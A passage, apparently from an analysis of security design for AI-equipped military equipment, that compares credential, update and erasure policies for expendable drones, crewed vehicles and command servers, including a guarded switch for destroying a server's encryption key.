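| Credentials | Valid for one flight | Valid for longer than the mission | Long-lived for basic work, short-lived for exports |
| Updates | Between flights, on a few drones first | During maintenance | After tests on an identical server |
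| Service port | Disabled | Under the armour, opened with a token | In a locked room |

For the drone, strict security is nearly always right. Its owner expects to lose it, so a false erasure does little more harm than one failed flight. But heavy encryption or a second sensor could cost more than the drone is worth. Sen and Dasgupta suggest tiered protection, with light measures on simple devices and demanding ones on more capable machines nearby. The crew's ground station could check updates and hold the keys for a whole batch of drones.

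A crewed vehicle needs the opposite default for anything that keeps its occupants alive. If a credential expires in combat, the crew may lose the map or the target list but must still be able to drive, talk and defend themselves. The designer can ensure this only by separating those functions from the AI early in the design, because if they share a computer, a lockout will stop both.

The command server holds the most secrets, but the people around it can tell a power cut from an assault. At the capture rate in the table, automatic erasure would be wrong about five times out of six, and each mistake could leave the whole unit without its command server. Leaving the decision to people is reasonable only if they can carry it out under pressure, which the EP-3 crew could not. A guarded switch that destroys the server's encryption key is faster than an axe, and staff can practise using it on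 a spare key.
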